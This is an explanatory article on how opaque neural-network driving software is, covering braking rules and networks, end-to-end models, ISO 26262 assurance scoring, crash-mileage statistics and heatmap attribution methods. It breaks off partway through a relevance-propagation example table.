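# Opaqueness of AI-based driving systems and its use as a stand-in for ease of analysis

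## What makes the software of a self-driving car opaque?

The software in a self-driving car uses data from cameras and other sensors to steer, accelerate and brake. Much of that software now consists of neural networks, which engineers train on recorded driving instead of programming by hand. A system is opaque to the extent that people cannot tell from its inner workings why it produces its outputs. Neural networks are very opaque, since an engineer can read every number in one and still not know why the car braked.

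Researchers try to make driving software less opaque largely because they assume that this makes it easier to analyse. Analysability is how easily engineers can diagnose a fault in a system, find its cause and judge the effect of a change. Opaqueness is a different property, and whether it reliably indicates analysability depends on what is opaque in a driving system and to whom.

### What a neural network computes

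A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. In a driving network, the input might be the brightness values of the pixels in a camera image. The first layer multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the products, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a simple fixed function, commonly one that turns negative values into zero. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, using its own weights and constants. The last layer's result is the output, such as a steering command. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

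Training sets the parameters, so nobody picks them by hand. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe training a steering network that they built at the chip maker NVIDIA. They recorded camera images while people drove, along with the steering command at each moment. (They wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so that driving straight gives zero and not infinity.) In training, the network computes a command for a recorded image, and the training program squares the difference between that command and the human one. Back-propagation then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error, and the program adjusts each one a small step in that direction. After enough repetitions the network steers much as the people did, although nobody has given it a definition of a lane.

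### A braking rule and a braking network

Automatic emergency braking is a small-scale example of the difference between programming and training. The classic program computes the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and brakes when the result falls below a threshold. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (Khayyat, Arrigoni and Cheli, 2021) gives 2 seconds as the usual threshold. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. At 45 metres, the time to collision is 3 seconds and the car does not brake. At 30 metres, it is 2 seconds, and the car brakes once it gets any closer.

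An engineer can see from this rule that braking depends on distance and closing speed, not on the colour of the lorry, and that raising the threshold to 2.5 seconds would move the braking point from 30 metres to 37.5. The engineer can also find a fault by calculation. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, full braking from 15 metres per second takes about 14 metres, so 30 metres is ample. On a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.3, it takes about 38 metres, so the rule starts braking 8 metres too late. One variant that Khayyat and colleagues review corrects this by replacing the fixed 2 seconds with the car's speed divided by 2μg, where μ is the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. For the slippery road, this gives about 2.5 seconds.

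*Optimizing Collision Warnings* (2026) points out that time to collision assumes constant speed and ignores how quickly a particular car's brakes respond. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, add that such rules are brittle when sensors are noisy or the tracking of other road users goes wrong. They work at the carmaker Li Auto, which uses a trained network for the braking decision in hundreds of thousands of cars. The network takes in the last 60 frames of positions, speeds, accelerations and headings for the car and the road users around it, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The car brakes when the number passes a set threshold. Over a billion kilometres, cars with the network drove 35% further without an accident than cars with the rules alone.

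An engineer can read the network's list of inputs, the arrangement of its layers and the threshold on its output from the file, but not the distance at which the car will brake for a stopped lorry. To find that distance, the engineer has to run the network on that case, and the result doesn't show how the car will respond to a motorcycle. Lowering the threshold will make the car brake more readily everywhere, but the engineer can only find out by how much through further runs. Wang and colleagues warn that errors in automatically generated training labels can cause "seemingly inexplicable false activations" in ordinary driving. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and their remedy is to screen the labels against the physics of motion and train the network differently.

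### From the modular pipeline to the end-to-end model

To automate the whole driving task, rather than a single function such as emergency braking, engineers long relied on a modular pipeline, which is software divided into separate stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes these stages. Localisation works out where the car is on a map. Perception then turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next several seconds. Planning produces a path for the car, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

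If such a car brakes too late for a pedestrian, an engineer can inspect the data passed between the stages. If the object list has no pedestrian in it, the fault lies in perception or the sensors. If the pedestrian is listed but the forecast shows her standing still, the fault lies in prediction. This is why Nebot and Berrio Perez credit the design with simpler debugging and with parts that engineers can replace one at a time. Although engineers can read the data passed between stages, they may not be able to read every stage itself, since the perception stage may be a neural network.

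An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a planned path or control commands. The idea goes back to a 1989 system called ALVINN, and NVIDIA revived it in 2016 with far more data and computing power. NVIDIA's network had 9 layers and about 250,000 parameters, and its builders had collected about 72 hours of driving. On a typical trip in New Jersey, it steered for roughly 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. Bojarski and colleagues deliberately gave up readable intermediate outputs, such as detected lanes. They argued that engineers choose these steps because people find them easy to interpret, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. They intended the early layers to extract features and the late ones to act as a controller, but found that end-to-end training doesn't allow the two to be cleanly separated.

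The approach has since reached ordinary traffic. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) is a vision-language-action model. It takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory, the sequence of future positions planned for its own car. It has about 10.5 billion parameters, some 42,000 times as many as the 2016 network, and its training data include 80,000 hours of driving. NVIDIA's larger *Alpamayo 2 Super*, released in August 2026, has 34 billion parameters.

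The table sets out what an engineer can inspect in each design after that late braking.

| | Modular pipeline | NVIDIA's 2016 network | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | List with positions and speeds | None | None as a separate output; the text may mention some |
| Predicted movements of others | A forecast path for each object | None | None as a separate output; the text may mention some |
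| Planned path | Trajectory | None | 64 positions covering 6.4 seconds |
| Commands | Steering, throttle and brake | Steering only, as 1/r | Acceleration and curvature, which determine the trajectory |

So the object list and the forecasts disappear, while the planned path has come back. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) regard the return of the trajectory as a real gain, because engineers can check a path for collisions or for leaving the road before the car follows it. They also note that many systems now called end-to-end keep some internal structure, such as a map of occupied space. Some of that structure exists only during training and not in the model in the car. Whether the text reflects what produced the trajectory is a separate question.

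### Where the opaqueness comes from

People who call a driving network a black box may mean several things. One is its size. At one parameter per second, a person would need three days to read through the 2016 network and about 330 years to read through Alpamayo 1.5. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) attributes the unreadability of neural networks to their size together with their abstraction. Ordinary programs can also be too large for one engineer to hold in mind, as Tesla's old code was, but any engineer could open a given line of that code and see what it did.

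A network is opaque partly because most of its internal quantities match no human concept. Unlike the number 2 in the braking rule, which stands for two seconds, a weight of 0.0137 in a network stands for nothing in particular. Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that a network's parameters have a merely instrumental meaning, as the values that let it minimise its prediction error. Even a network small enough to print on one page would be opaque in this way. Some of a network's internal activity does match human concepts, though. When Bojarski and colleagues fed their network a picture of an unpaved road, the activity of its first two layers clearly showed the outline of the road, although nobody had trained the network to find road edges. A picture of a forest produced mostly noise.

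The lack of a complete specification also makes the software opaque. A programmer who writes a braking rule can compare it with a written requirement. But no one has written a complete definition of "pedestrian" that a computer could apply to pixels, one that includes a man in a wheelchair and a child half hidden by a pushchair but excludes a figure on a poster. Developers use labelled examples instead. Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, a survey by researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and Sorbonne University, observe that the requirements a neural network should meet are hard to specify, which makes rigorous validation hard. Examples also contain gaps and disagreements that a written definition might have exposed. Kuznietsov and colleagues cite evidence of a bias towards missing pedestrians who are children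 or have darker skin. At Li Auto, the people who labelled recordings for the braking network differed in how much risk they would tolerate, so they did not agree on when the car should have braked in borderline cases. Even an engineer who could follow every step inside such a network would need a standard to judge the steps against.

Commercial secrecy also makes driving software opaque, and it is the only one of these causes that a company could remove immediately. It affects even the simplest software. Khayyat and colleagues describe a commercial braking rule step by step but omit its deceleration levels at the request of their research partners. Nebot and Berrio Perez can only repeat what "various reports" claim about the design of Tesla's version 14. In contrast, anyone can download the parameters of Alpamayo 1.5, though part of its training data remains proprietary. Publishing the parameters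 makes the network less secret, but it does not help readers understand why the network plans a given path.

### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

Facchini and Termine argue that what people mean by calling a system opaque depends on their purposes, background knowledge and cognitive abilities, so opaqueness is not a fixed property of a network like its number of layers. Their best example comes from the study of human vision, where researchers regard neural networks as *more* transparent than systems of rules, because a network can show how something built a little like a brain could carry out the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a network and a simple decision tree equally opaque, because neither contains the mechanism.

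The explanation a self-driving car needs to provide depends on who needs it. A passenger who wants to know why the car is slowing down may need only the words "cyclist ahead". After a crash, a court needs much more, and the engineer who must prevent a repeat needs a cause that she can change. Because analysability concerns faults and changes, the engineer's needs are the relevant ones here, and a display that reassures passengers may not meet them.

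Héder (2020), in *The epistemic opacity of autonomous systems and the ethical consequences*, also defines opaqueness in relation to engineers, as a barrier between them and their own creation. The barrier exists even though in software "details are knowable down to the last bit", and the network is only one of its causes. Héder imagines two self-driving cars that differ only in colour, one bright yellow and the other pale grey. The grey one has more accidents because pedestrians notice it less, and nothing in the software design could have revealed that. In another example, a processor slows down on a hot day, completes fewer calculations, and classifies an object less well than it would have in cooler weather. Héder concludes that such systems are hopelessly opaque at the design stage and that engineers must learn how they behave by testing them among people.

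That conclusion is stronger for prediction than for diagnosis. Designers may be unable to foresee the effect of heat, but an engineer investigating a failure can look up the processor's temperature in a log. Still, Héder's cases show a limit to what a readable network could achieve, because some of a car's faults lie outside its network.

### What an explanation has to do

An explanation is anything produced to account for a model's output, such as a heatmap laid over the camera image, a rule or a sentence. A model is interpretable if its builders designed it so that a person can follow how inputs lead to outputs. The braking rule is interpretable and needs no separate explanation. A network usually needs one, which may concern a single decision (why the car braked at this crossing this morning) or the whole model (under what conditions it brakes at crossings). One line of code answers both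 questions for the rule, but for a network the answers differ, and a hundred correct explanations of single decisions need not add up to a correct general one. Zablocki and colleagues note that legal institutions may want either an account of one malfunction or a disclosure of how the system works in general.

Three properties decide whether an explanation can help with analysis.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose a car brakes at a crossing and a heatmap highlights a pedestrian on the kerb. If an engineer edits the pedestrian out of the recording and the model still brakes, because it was responding to the shadow of a bridge, then the heatmap was plausible but unfaithful. Zablocki and colleagues point out that an interpretable system gives faithful explanations by design. Explanations added afterwards are not guaranteed to be faithful,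 and their makers may have tuned them to persuade.

*Coverage* is the share of a model's behaviour that an explanation, or a readable part of the model, accounts for. Suppose engineers extract rules from a driving network that match its braking on motorways but fail at junctions. If 70% of braking events happen on motorways, the rules cover at most 70% of the network's braking, and the accidents may well happen in the part they don't cover.

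An explanation is *usable* if it helps a person find or correct a fault. For example, if a model brakes late behind certain lorries and an explanation traces its braking to lit brake lights, an engineer can check whether those lorries had broken lights, collect more recordings of such vehicles, and retrain the model. A heatmap that colours the whole lorry red might be perfectly faithful and still not help her find or correct the fault.

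These properties can conflict. A printout of all of a network's parameters and arithmetic is faithful and complete, but no one can use it. Zablocki and colleagues report a similar point from earlier work, that a full description of a system is a complete explanation even when it is incomprehensible. Making the printout short enough for a person to follow means leaving things out, and someone then has to check that what remains is still true.

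### How researchers measure driving

Anyone who makes a driving model more interpretable has to show that it still drives well, and the result depends heavily on the type of test. In an open-loop test, the model plans a trajectory from recorded images, and the recording continues unchanged whatever the model chose. In a closed-loop test, which runs in a simulator or on a road, the model's choices affect what happens next.

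The usual open-loop measure is displacement error, the average distance in metres between the matching points of two trajectories, here the model's and the human driver's:

$$\text{displacement error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i - q_i\rVert$$

where *pᵢ* is the model's planned position at moment *i*, *qᵢ* is the human's actual position, and *N* is the number of moments compared. If the planned path is off by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.3 metres at three successive moments, the error is 0.7 metres. For Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA gives 1.11 metres over 6.4 seconds on 937 difficult recorded samples, counting the best of six trajectories each time. The company reports a closed-loop result separately, a score of 0.81 in a simulator called AlpaSim.

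In 2016, a team at NVIDIA used a simple closed-loop test, in which a simulator shifted and rotated each recorded image to match where the network's steering would have taken the car. When the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a six-second human intervention and reset the car's position. Ten interventions in 600 seconds would therefore mean 90% autonomy. An open-loop test cannot detect this kind of drift, because every recorded frame shows the road from the human driver's path, however the network steers.

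According to Guan and colleagues, the two kinds of test also disagree because open-loop scores penalise safe paths that differ from the human's and leave out how other road users would have reacted. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, ran a driving model called VaVAM in a closed-loop simulator and compared its plans with the human path. Plans from runs that ended in a collision were closer to the human path (median distance 1.2 metres) than plans from runs that the model completed (2.0 metres). When the researchers smoothed the middle of each plan and kept its endpoint, displacement error changed by about 3 centimetres, while the closed-loop score rose from 23.1 to 39.6. Displacement error measures each position separately, so it doesn't capture jerks and sudden accelerations that the car cannot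 carry out.

Better open-loop measures exist. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight driving methods, a small sample, and found that a score combining safety with progress along the route ranked them much as a closed-loop test did. The rank correlation was 0.90, though some pairs swapped places. However, *LaWanle* (2026) cites a test covering 28 kinds of safety-critical event in which gains in open-loop score did not reliably carry over to closed-loop driving. The best of 20 learned driving models handled 62% of the cases, while a planner made of hand-written rules handled 81%.

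## Why do researchers try to reduce opaqueness?

Driving tests show how often a model fails, but an engineer who has to correct a failure also needs its cause. Researchers who work on opaqueness expect causes to be easier to find in a model that people can follow. Papers seldom set out the reasoning in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. A carmaker has to show that its software keeps each foreseeable danger in check. Safety engineers do so by tracing the danger to a written requirement, and the requirement to the code that meets it.
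2. They can only do this tracing if the software is analysable.
3. Analysability is hard to measure until something has gone wrong and an engineer has tried to find out why.
4. Opaqueness shows much earlier, as soon as the model exists. So researchers reduce opaqueness and expect analysability to improve with it.

Opaqueness is then a stand-in for poor analysability, much as tread depth is a stand-in for a tyre's grip on a wet road. A garage can measure tread in seconds, and the measurement is useful because braking tests have linked worn tread to longer stopping distances. The link between opaqueness and poor analysability needs more argument.

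### From a hazard to a line of code

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe how engineers work under it. Engineers first list the hazards, which are events or states of the system that could cause a crash, such as following another vehicle too closely. They give each hazard a risk rating, called an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The rating determines how rigorous the work has to be. They then write a safety goal for each hazard and refine it step by step into requirements for the hardware and the software.

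With the simple braking rule, the hazard is that the car fails to brake for a stopped lorry. One software requirement might be to send a full braking command whenever the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. An engineer can find the line of code that makes this comparison. If the car later hits a lorry on a wet road, she can trace the crash back to that line and then to the requirement, which was written on the assumption that the road would be dry.

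Engineers check each stage of this work through verification and testing. In verification, they compare a design or program with the specification from the previous stage. In testing, they run the software and look at the results. Much verification is white-box, meaning that people examine the inside of the software, for example by reading through the code together. Finally, the engineers assemble a safety case, a documented argument that they found the hazards, set adequate requirements and met them.

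The engineer can write the same requirement for a trained braking network, but she cannot trace it to the weights that meet it or, after a crash, identify the weights that failed to meet it.

### What analysability is, and why it is hard to measure

The usual definition of analysability comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard on the quality of software and other computer products, which ISO (2023) has revised. According to the wording reproduced by arc42, a software architecture project, a product is analysable if people can effectively and efficiently assess the impact of an intended change, diagnose deficiencies or the causes of failures, and identify the parts to modify. This last task is difficult with a neural network. At Li Auto, for example, the remedy for false braking lay in the training rather than in the finished software.

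The standard classes analysability under maintainability and treats safety as a separate quality. That makes sense for office software, where poor analysability mostly slows down the maintainers. In a car, the safety case depends on tracing failures to their causes, so analysability also affects safety.

A draft companion standard from ISO (2026) proposes three ratios for measuring analysability. The first is the number of operations that the product logs divided by the number that people need to trace. Driving software that logs 190 of 200 such operations scores 0.95. The second is the share of required diagnostic functions that the developers have built, and the third is the share of built functions that are useful for finding causes.

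A driving network could get a perfect score for logging. Its developers can record every camera frame, internal value and planned trajectory and still have no idea why the car swerved. The ratio of useful functions is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but a team can only calculate it after it has had some causes to look for. The same is true of the most direct measure, the hours an engineer needs to find a fault. Developers could plant faults and time the search, but this is slow, and planted faults may not resemble real ones. A researcher with a newly trained model would understandably rather ask whether anyone can follow how it works.

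### Counting the methods that opaqueness rules out

Salay and Czarnecki, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, quantified how much opaqueness hinders safety assurance. They counted 83 software methods in ISO 26262. Some prevent faults through good habits such as naming conventions, others find faults through verification or testing, and a few help the system tolerate the faults that remain. Salay and Czarnecki regarded verification and testing as the core of safety assurance and asked how many of these methods engineers could still apply to a learned component.

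They saw two obstacles. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can read a neural network. To separate the effects, they scored one case in which the specification is missing but people can read the implementation, and another in which the specification exists but the implementation is unreadable. For a given ASIL *a*, the score is

$$S(a)=\frac{c_1w_1+c_2w_2+\dots+c_kw_k}{w_1+w_2+\dots+w_k}$$

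where *k* is the number of verification methods or of testing methods. The weight *wᵢ* is 1 if the standard recommends method *i* at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. *cᵢ* is 1 if engineers can still use the method in the case under study, and 0 if they can't. The score is therefore the weighted share of methods that survive.

Three invented verification methods show how it works:

| Invented method | Weight *w* at ASIL D | Usable with a specification but no readable implementation? | Usable with a readable implementation but no specification? |
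|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the code against its requirements | 2 | No | No |
| Walking through the code to look for bad logic | 1 | No | Yes |
| Comparing outputs with those of a second, independently built component | 1 | Yes | Yes |

For the unreadable component, the score is (0 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.25. For the readable component without a specification, it is (0 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.50. The walk-through still counts in the second case because, as Salay and Czarnecki point out, everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians and can spot bad logic without a written definition. If the inspection were weighted 1 at ASIL A, the scores there would be 0.33 and 0.67. Salay and Czarnecki averaged the results over all four levels.

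Their scores for the real methods were:

| | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Readable implementation, no specification | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Opaqueness rules out about three quarters of verification but hardly any testing. This is expected, since a tester only has to supply inputs and check outputs. A missing specification rules out about half of each. As far as ease of analysis is concerned, making networks less opaque therefore helps almost entirely with verification, and a company that intends to rely on tests would gain little from it.

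A network that detects pedestrians is usually hard to read and also lacks a specification. Salay and Czarnecki did not score this combination, but any method that works under both handicaps must also work under either one alone, so at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing can remain. Making the network fully readable would raise verification to 0.50. Raising it further would also require a specification.

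The scores are limited because they count methods rather than the faults each method finds, so a walk-through that rarely catches anything can weigh as much as one that catches many faults. They also depend on a list drawn up for software written by people, which could be a reason to change the list instead of the networks. (Standards bodies have since published ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with AI in road vehicles.) And the scores assume that networks serve only as individual components in a modular pipeline. An earlier paper, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), advised against encouraging end-to-end models under the standard, because any division of tasks inside such a model emerges during training and can change arbitrarily when developers retrain it.

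Salay and Czarnecki first recommend avoiding learned components wherever a program will do, rather than waiting for readable networks. The requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is impossible to specify fully. Engineers can fully specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and meet it with radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing. Detecting every obstacle is enough if the car only has to avoid hitting people. The car needs to identify which obstacle is a pedestrian only if it cannot avoid hitting one of two.

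Where machine learning is unavoidable, some researchers recommend partial specifications. For example, a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, and a pedestrian who appears one pixel further to the right is still a pedestrian. Engineers can check a network's answers against such statements without understanding its weights, which restores some of the ability to analyze the system that opaqueness seems to remove.

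### Judging the car by its behaviour

Some safety engineers would go further and put the car's behaviour first. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), engineers at TU Braunschweig and companies including Mercedes-Benz and the lorry maker MAN, argue in the position paper *What's Really Different with AI?* that people blame AI for difficulties that come from the road. Nobody can foresee every situation a car will meet in traffic, and this would be true even if programmers had written all of its software by hand.

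In an invented case that illustrates the approach, an automated car approaches a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. Before anyone has decided how to build the software, the engineers can identify the dangerous behaviour, which is staying in lane at a speed that leaves no time to stop. They can also identify the flaw behind it, which is that the specification omitted hidden areas from which people might emerge. The type of software matters only after that. If it is a trained network, the remedy includes a new requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

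Here the engineers have traced a hazard to a requirement without examining the inside of a network. The trace ends at a dataset rather than a line of code. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) similarly concludes that safety assurance has to shift towards methods based on data. The approach works well when the engineers omitted a requirement, as in Héder's example of the grey car that pedestrians overlook. It helps much less when the requirement was right and the training set was full of hidden pedestrians, but the car still did not slow down. Nolte and colleagues partly accept this point, writing that the black-box character of learned models hinders the structural checks that are normal for other software.

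The crash records of driverless cars already on the road are a stronger argument for the behavioural view. The largest published record belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In September 2026 it published results covering more than 270 million driverless miles in five US cities up to the end of June. It reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

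These are the company's own figures, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024 and counted crashes serious enough to report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, or about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 200. Waymo did worse than human drivers in one of the four cities, Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

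Obtaining these numbers did not require anyone to interpret a network, and they measure the risk to a pedestrian in Phoenix better than any heatmap could. However, they apply only to the places where the cars drive, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see Waymo's use of mapped city roads as a limit. The numbers also do not show what caused a result. The result in Austin could come from the roads, the software or chance, and the company would have to investigate the crashes to find out which. The record is weaker still for deaths, which are so rare that even a large fleet gathers evidence about them slowly.

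### How many miles are enough?

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Let *R* be the probability that a car completes a mile without a fatal failure. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the probability of completing *n* miles without one is *Rⁿ*. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car with the same death rate has *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109.

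A long run without a death makes it less believable that the car is that dangerous. For 95% confidence that its rate is lower, the run has to be so long that a car with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time. With *C* for the confidence level, this gives

$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999999891} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years without a death to show that their death rate is below the human one. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, according to the version of the formula that allows for failures. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

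Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before putting cars on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet had covered 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now covered about 200 times as much, close to the 275 million miles in the calculation. This mileage does not settle whether its cars are safe, because the published summary groups deaths with serious injuries, and the benchmark of 1.09 covers all vehicle and road types, including motorcycles and rural highways.

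The formula also uses the same *R* for every mile, which assumes that the car doesn't change. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, points out that all the evidence is certain to be relevant only if nothing changes. But driving software changes constantly. Waymo's total rose by 50 million miles in three months, from about 220 million at the end of March 2026 to about 270 million at the end of June. If a company with such a fleet replaced its software every three months and counted only the current version's miles, even 50 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 6 deaths per 100 million miles, which is five and a half times the human rate.

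Injuries are common enough that a change in their rate shows up quickly. Waymo's figures imply about 185 injury crashes in 270 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. At the current pace of driving, that is roughly 11 a month, compared with 63 for human drivers. With a fleet of this size, a company can tell within weeks whether a new version still causes far fewer injuries than people do, but it would have to run the same version for well over a year to find this out for deaths.

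Discarding all the old miles after each update is too strict, because an update that changes how the car greets its passengers should not affect its braking. But to decide how much of the old evidence still counts, engineers have to judge what the change affects, which is the first ability in the ISO definition of analysability. A short calculation is enough for the braking rule, but the judgement is hard for a retrained network. Salay and colleagues note that training on the same data can produce different networks, and that two networks may differ greatly in structure even if they behave alike. They think this makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Developers can replay recorded drives through the new version and look for differences, but this covers only recorded situations.

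The contributor to the mailing list also objects that Kalra and Paddock assume no prior knowledge of the car's safety. Nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. This makes the mileage problem less hopeless, but it requires some other source of confidence before the first mile. White-box verification is one traditional source, and the one that opaqueness damages most.

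### What researchers build

The idea that opaqueness hinders approval has shaped publicly funded research, especially in Germany. SafeTRANS's *Roadmap on Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI based Safety-Critical Applications* (2023), which academics drew up with companies including Bosch, Volkswagen and the parts maker ZF, calls the lack of insight into how AI components reach decisions "a key blocking factor" for their use where safety is at stake. It asks how anyone can understand the causes of a malfunction without such insight, and so uses opaqueness as a stand-in for how easily a system can be analysed. KI Absicherung, a German project that ended in 2022, included explanation methods in its work on safety evidence for networks that detect pedestrians. A later project, Safe AI Engineering, has continued in this direction.

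Work on reducing opaqueness varies a good deal. Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 papers, gathered in September 2023, on explainable AI for safe or trustworthy driving and sorted them into five uses. Only one of these uses involves making the driving model, or part of it, interpretable.

| Use | What people can read | The driving model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The model, or a component of it | Interpretable, at least in part |
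| Interpretable surrogate model | A simpler model that imitates the opaque one | As opaque as before |
| Interpretable monitoring | A checker that runs beside the model and judges whether it is safe | As opaque as before |
| Auxiliary explanations | Intermediate information that the model supplies along with its output | Partly visible |
| Interpretable validation | The programs that control other agents in a test of the car | As opaque as before |

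A traffic-sign classifier in the review is an example of interpretable design. It extracts features such as colour and shape, then learns logical rules that combine them, so an engineer can check the rule for a stop sign. With a surrogate model, the engineer studies only a copy of the original model and hopes that the findings apply to the original. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that it is difficult to establish how closely the two match.

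Monitoring does not fit the stand-in argument very well. A readable checker that rejects any trajectory through a pedestrian can prevent a death even if nobody learns why the network proposed that trajectory. Such a checker makes the car safer and is easy to approve, but the network remains just as hard to correct. Interpretable validation, which accounts for only five of the papers, improves the tests and also does not change the network. Some work on opaqueness may therefore be worth doing even if the stand-in argument fails.

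### Three conditions for the stand-in

For the other uses, the argument holds only if what the engineer reads is faithful to the model, covers enough of its behaviour and is usable.

A safety case has to be about the software in the car, so the explanations it relies on must be faithful to that software. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish introspective explanations, which describe a model's actual reasoning, from justifications, which a system has learned to produce in the way a person might defend the same decision. They rule out justifications as a basis for assurance, although passengers may find them easier to understand. Justifications can also mislead engineers who are diagnosing a fault. If a car brakes for no good reason and the justification mentions a cyclist, an engineer may spend a month collecting recordings of cyclists when the network was reacting to a reflection in a shop window.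 According to the SafeTRANS roadmap, how to measure whether an explanation reflects the model's behaviour is an open problem.

How many hazards the extracted rules need to cover depends on which ones they miss. For example, a safety case might list 40 hazards, and the rules might account for the model's behaviour in 30 of them. For the other 10, the engineers have only tests and mileage. That may be enough if these are everyday situations, such as stopping at traffic lights, because the fleet will meet them thousands of times a day. But if they are rare and deadly, mileage provides much weaker evidence of how the model will behave.

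Usability is the easiest of the three to overlook. A printout of every parameter would be faithful and complete but no help. The draft ISO measure accounts for usability as the ratio of useful diagnostic functions to those built. A team that has built five diagnostic tools, such as a heatmap viewer and a surrogate model, but has found the cause of a fault with only one of them scores 0.2.

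## What do heatmaps and edited images reveal?

The easiest way to make a driving network less opaque is to leave it unchanged and work out which parts of the camera image mattered to a decision. The usual result is an attribution map, or heatmap, which colours each pixel or region by its estimated influence on the output. Zablocki and colleagues point out that explaining a model after training does not reduce its driving performance. Estimating this influence is hard, however, and different methods can produce quite different maps of the same decision.

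### Three ways to make a heatmap

Gradient attribution measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel. A pixel's gradient is the change in the output per unit of change in its brightness, for a very small change. Back-propagation, which is also used in training to adjust the parameters, can compute the gradients for all pixels in one pass.

Plain gradients can miss the cause of a decision. Suppose a network's braking output rises with the redness of a brake light until the redness reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the light in the image has a redness of 2, making it slightly paler changes nothing. The gradient is zero, and the map leaves out the very thing that made the car brake. A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, and blending in the real image step by step:

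$$IG_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here *f* is the network's output, *x* is the real image, *x′* is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the real image. With a baseline of zero, the gradient for the brake light is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in redness, 2, gives 1, which is the whole braking output. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies the method to trajectories planned from seven camera views. In one scene, the map for a newer version of the model had more colour around a pedestrian or similar road user at the front left, which the model's developers cautiously interpret as a possible extra cue.

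Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts at the output. It treats the output as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

where *aᵢ* is the activity of unit *i*, *wᵢⱼ* is the weight on its connection to unit *j* in the next layer, and *Rⱼ* is the relevance that unit *j* has received. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 0.8 has three inputs:

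| Input | Activity | Weight | Product | Share | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake light | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 60% | 0.48 |
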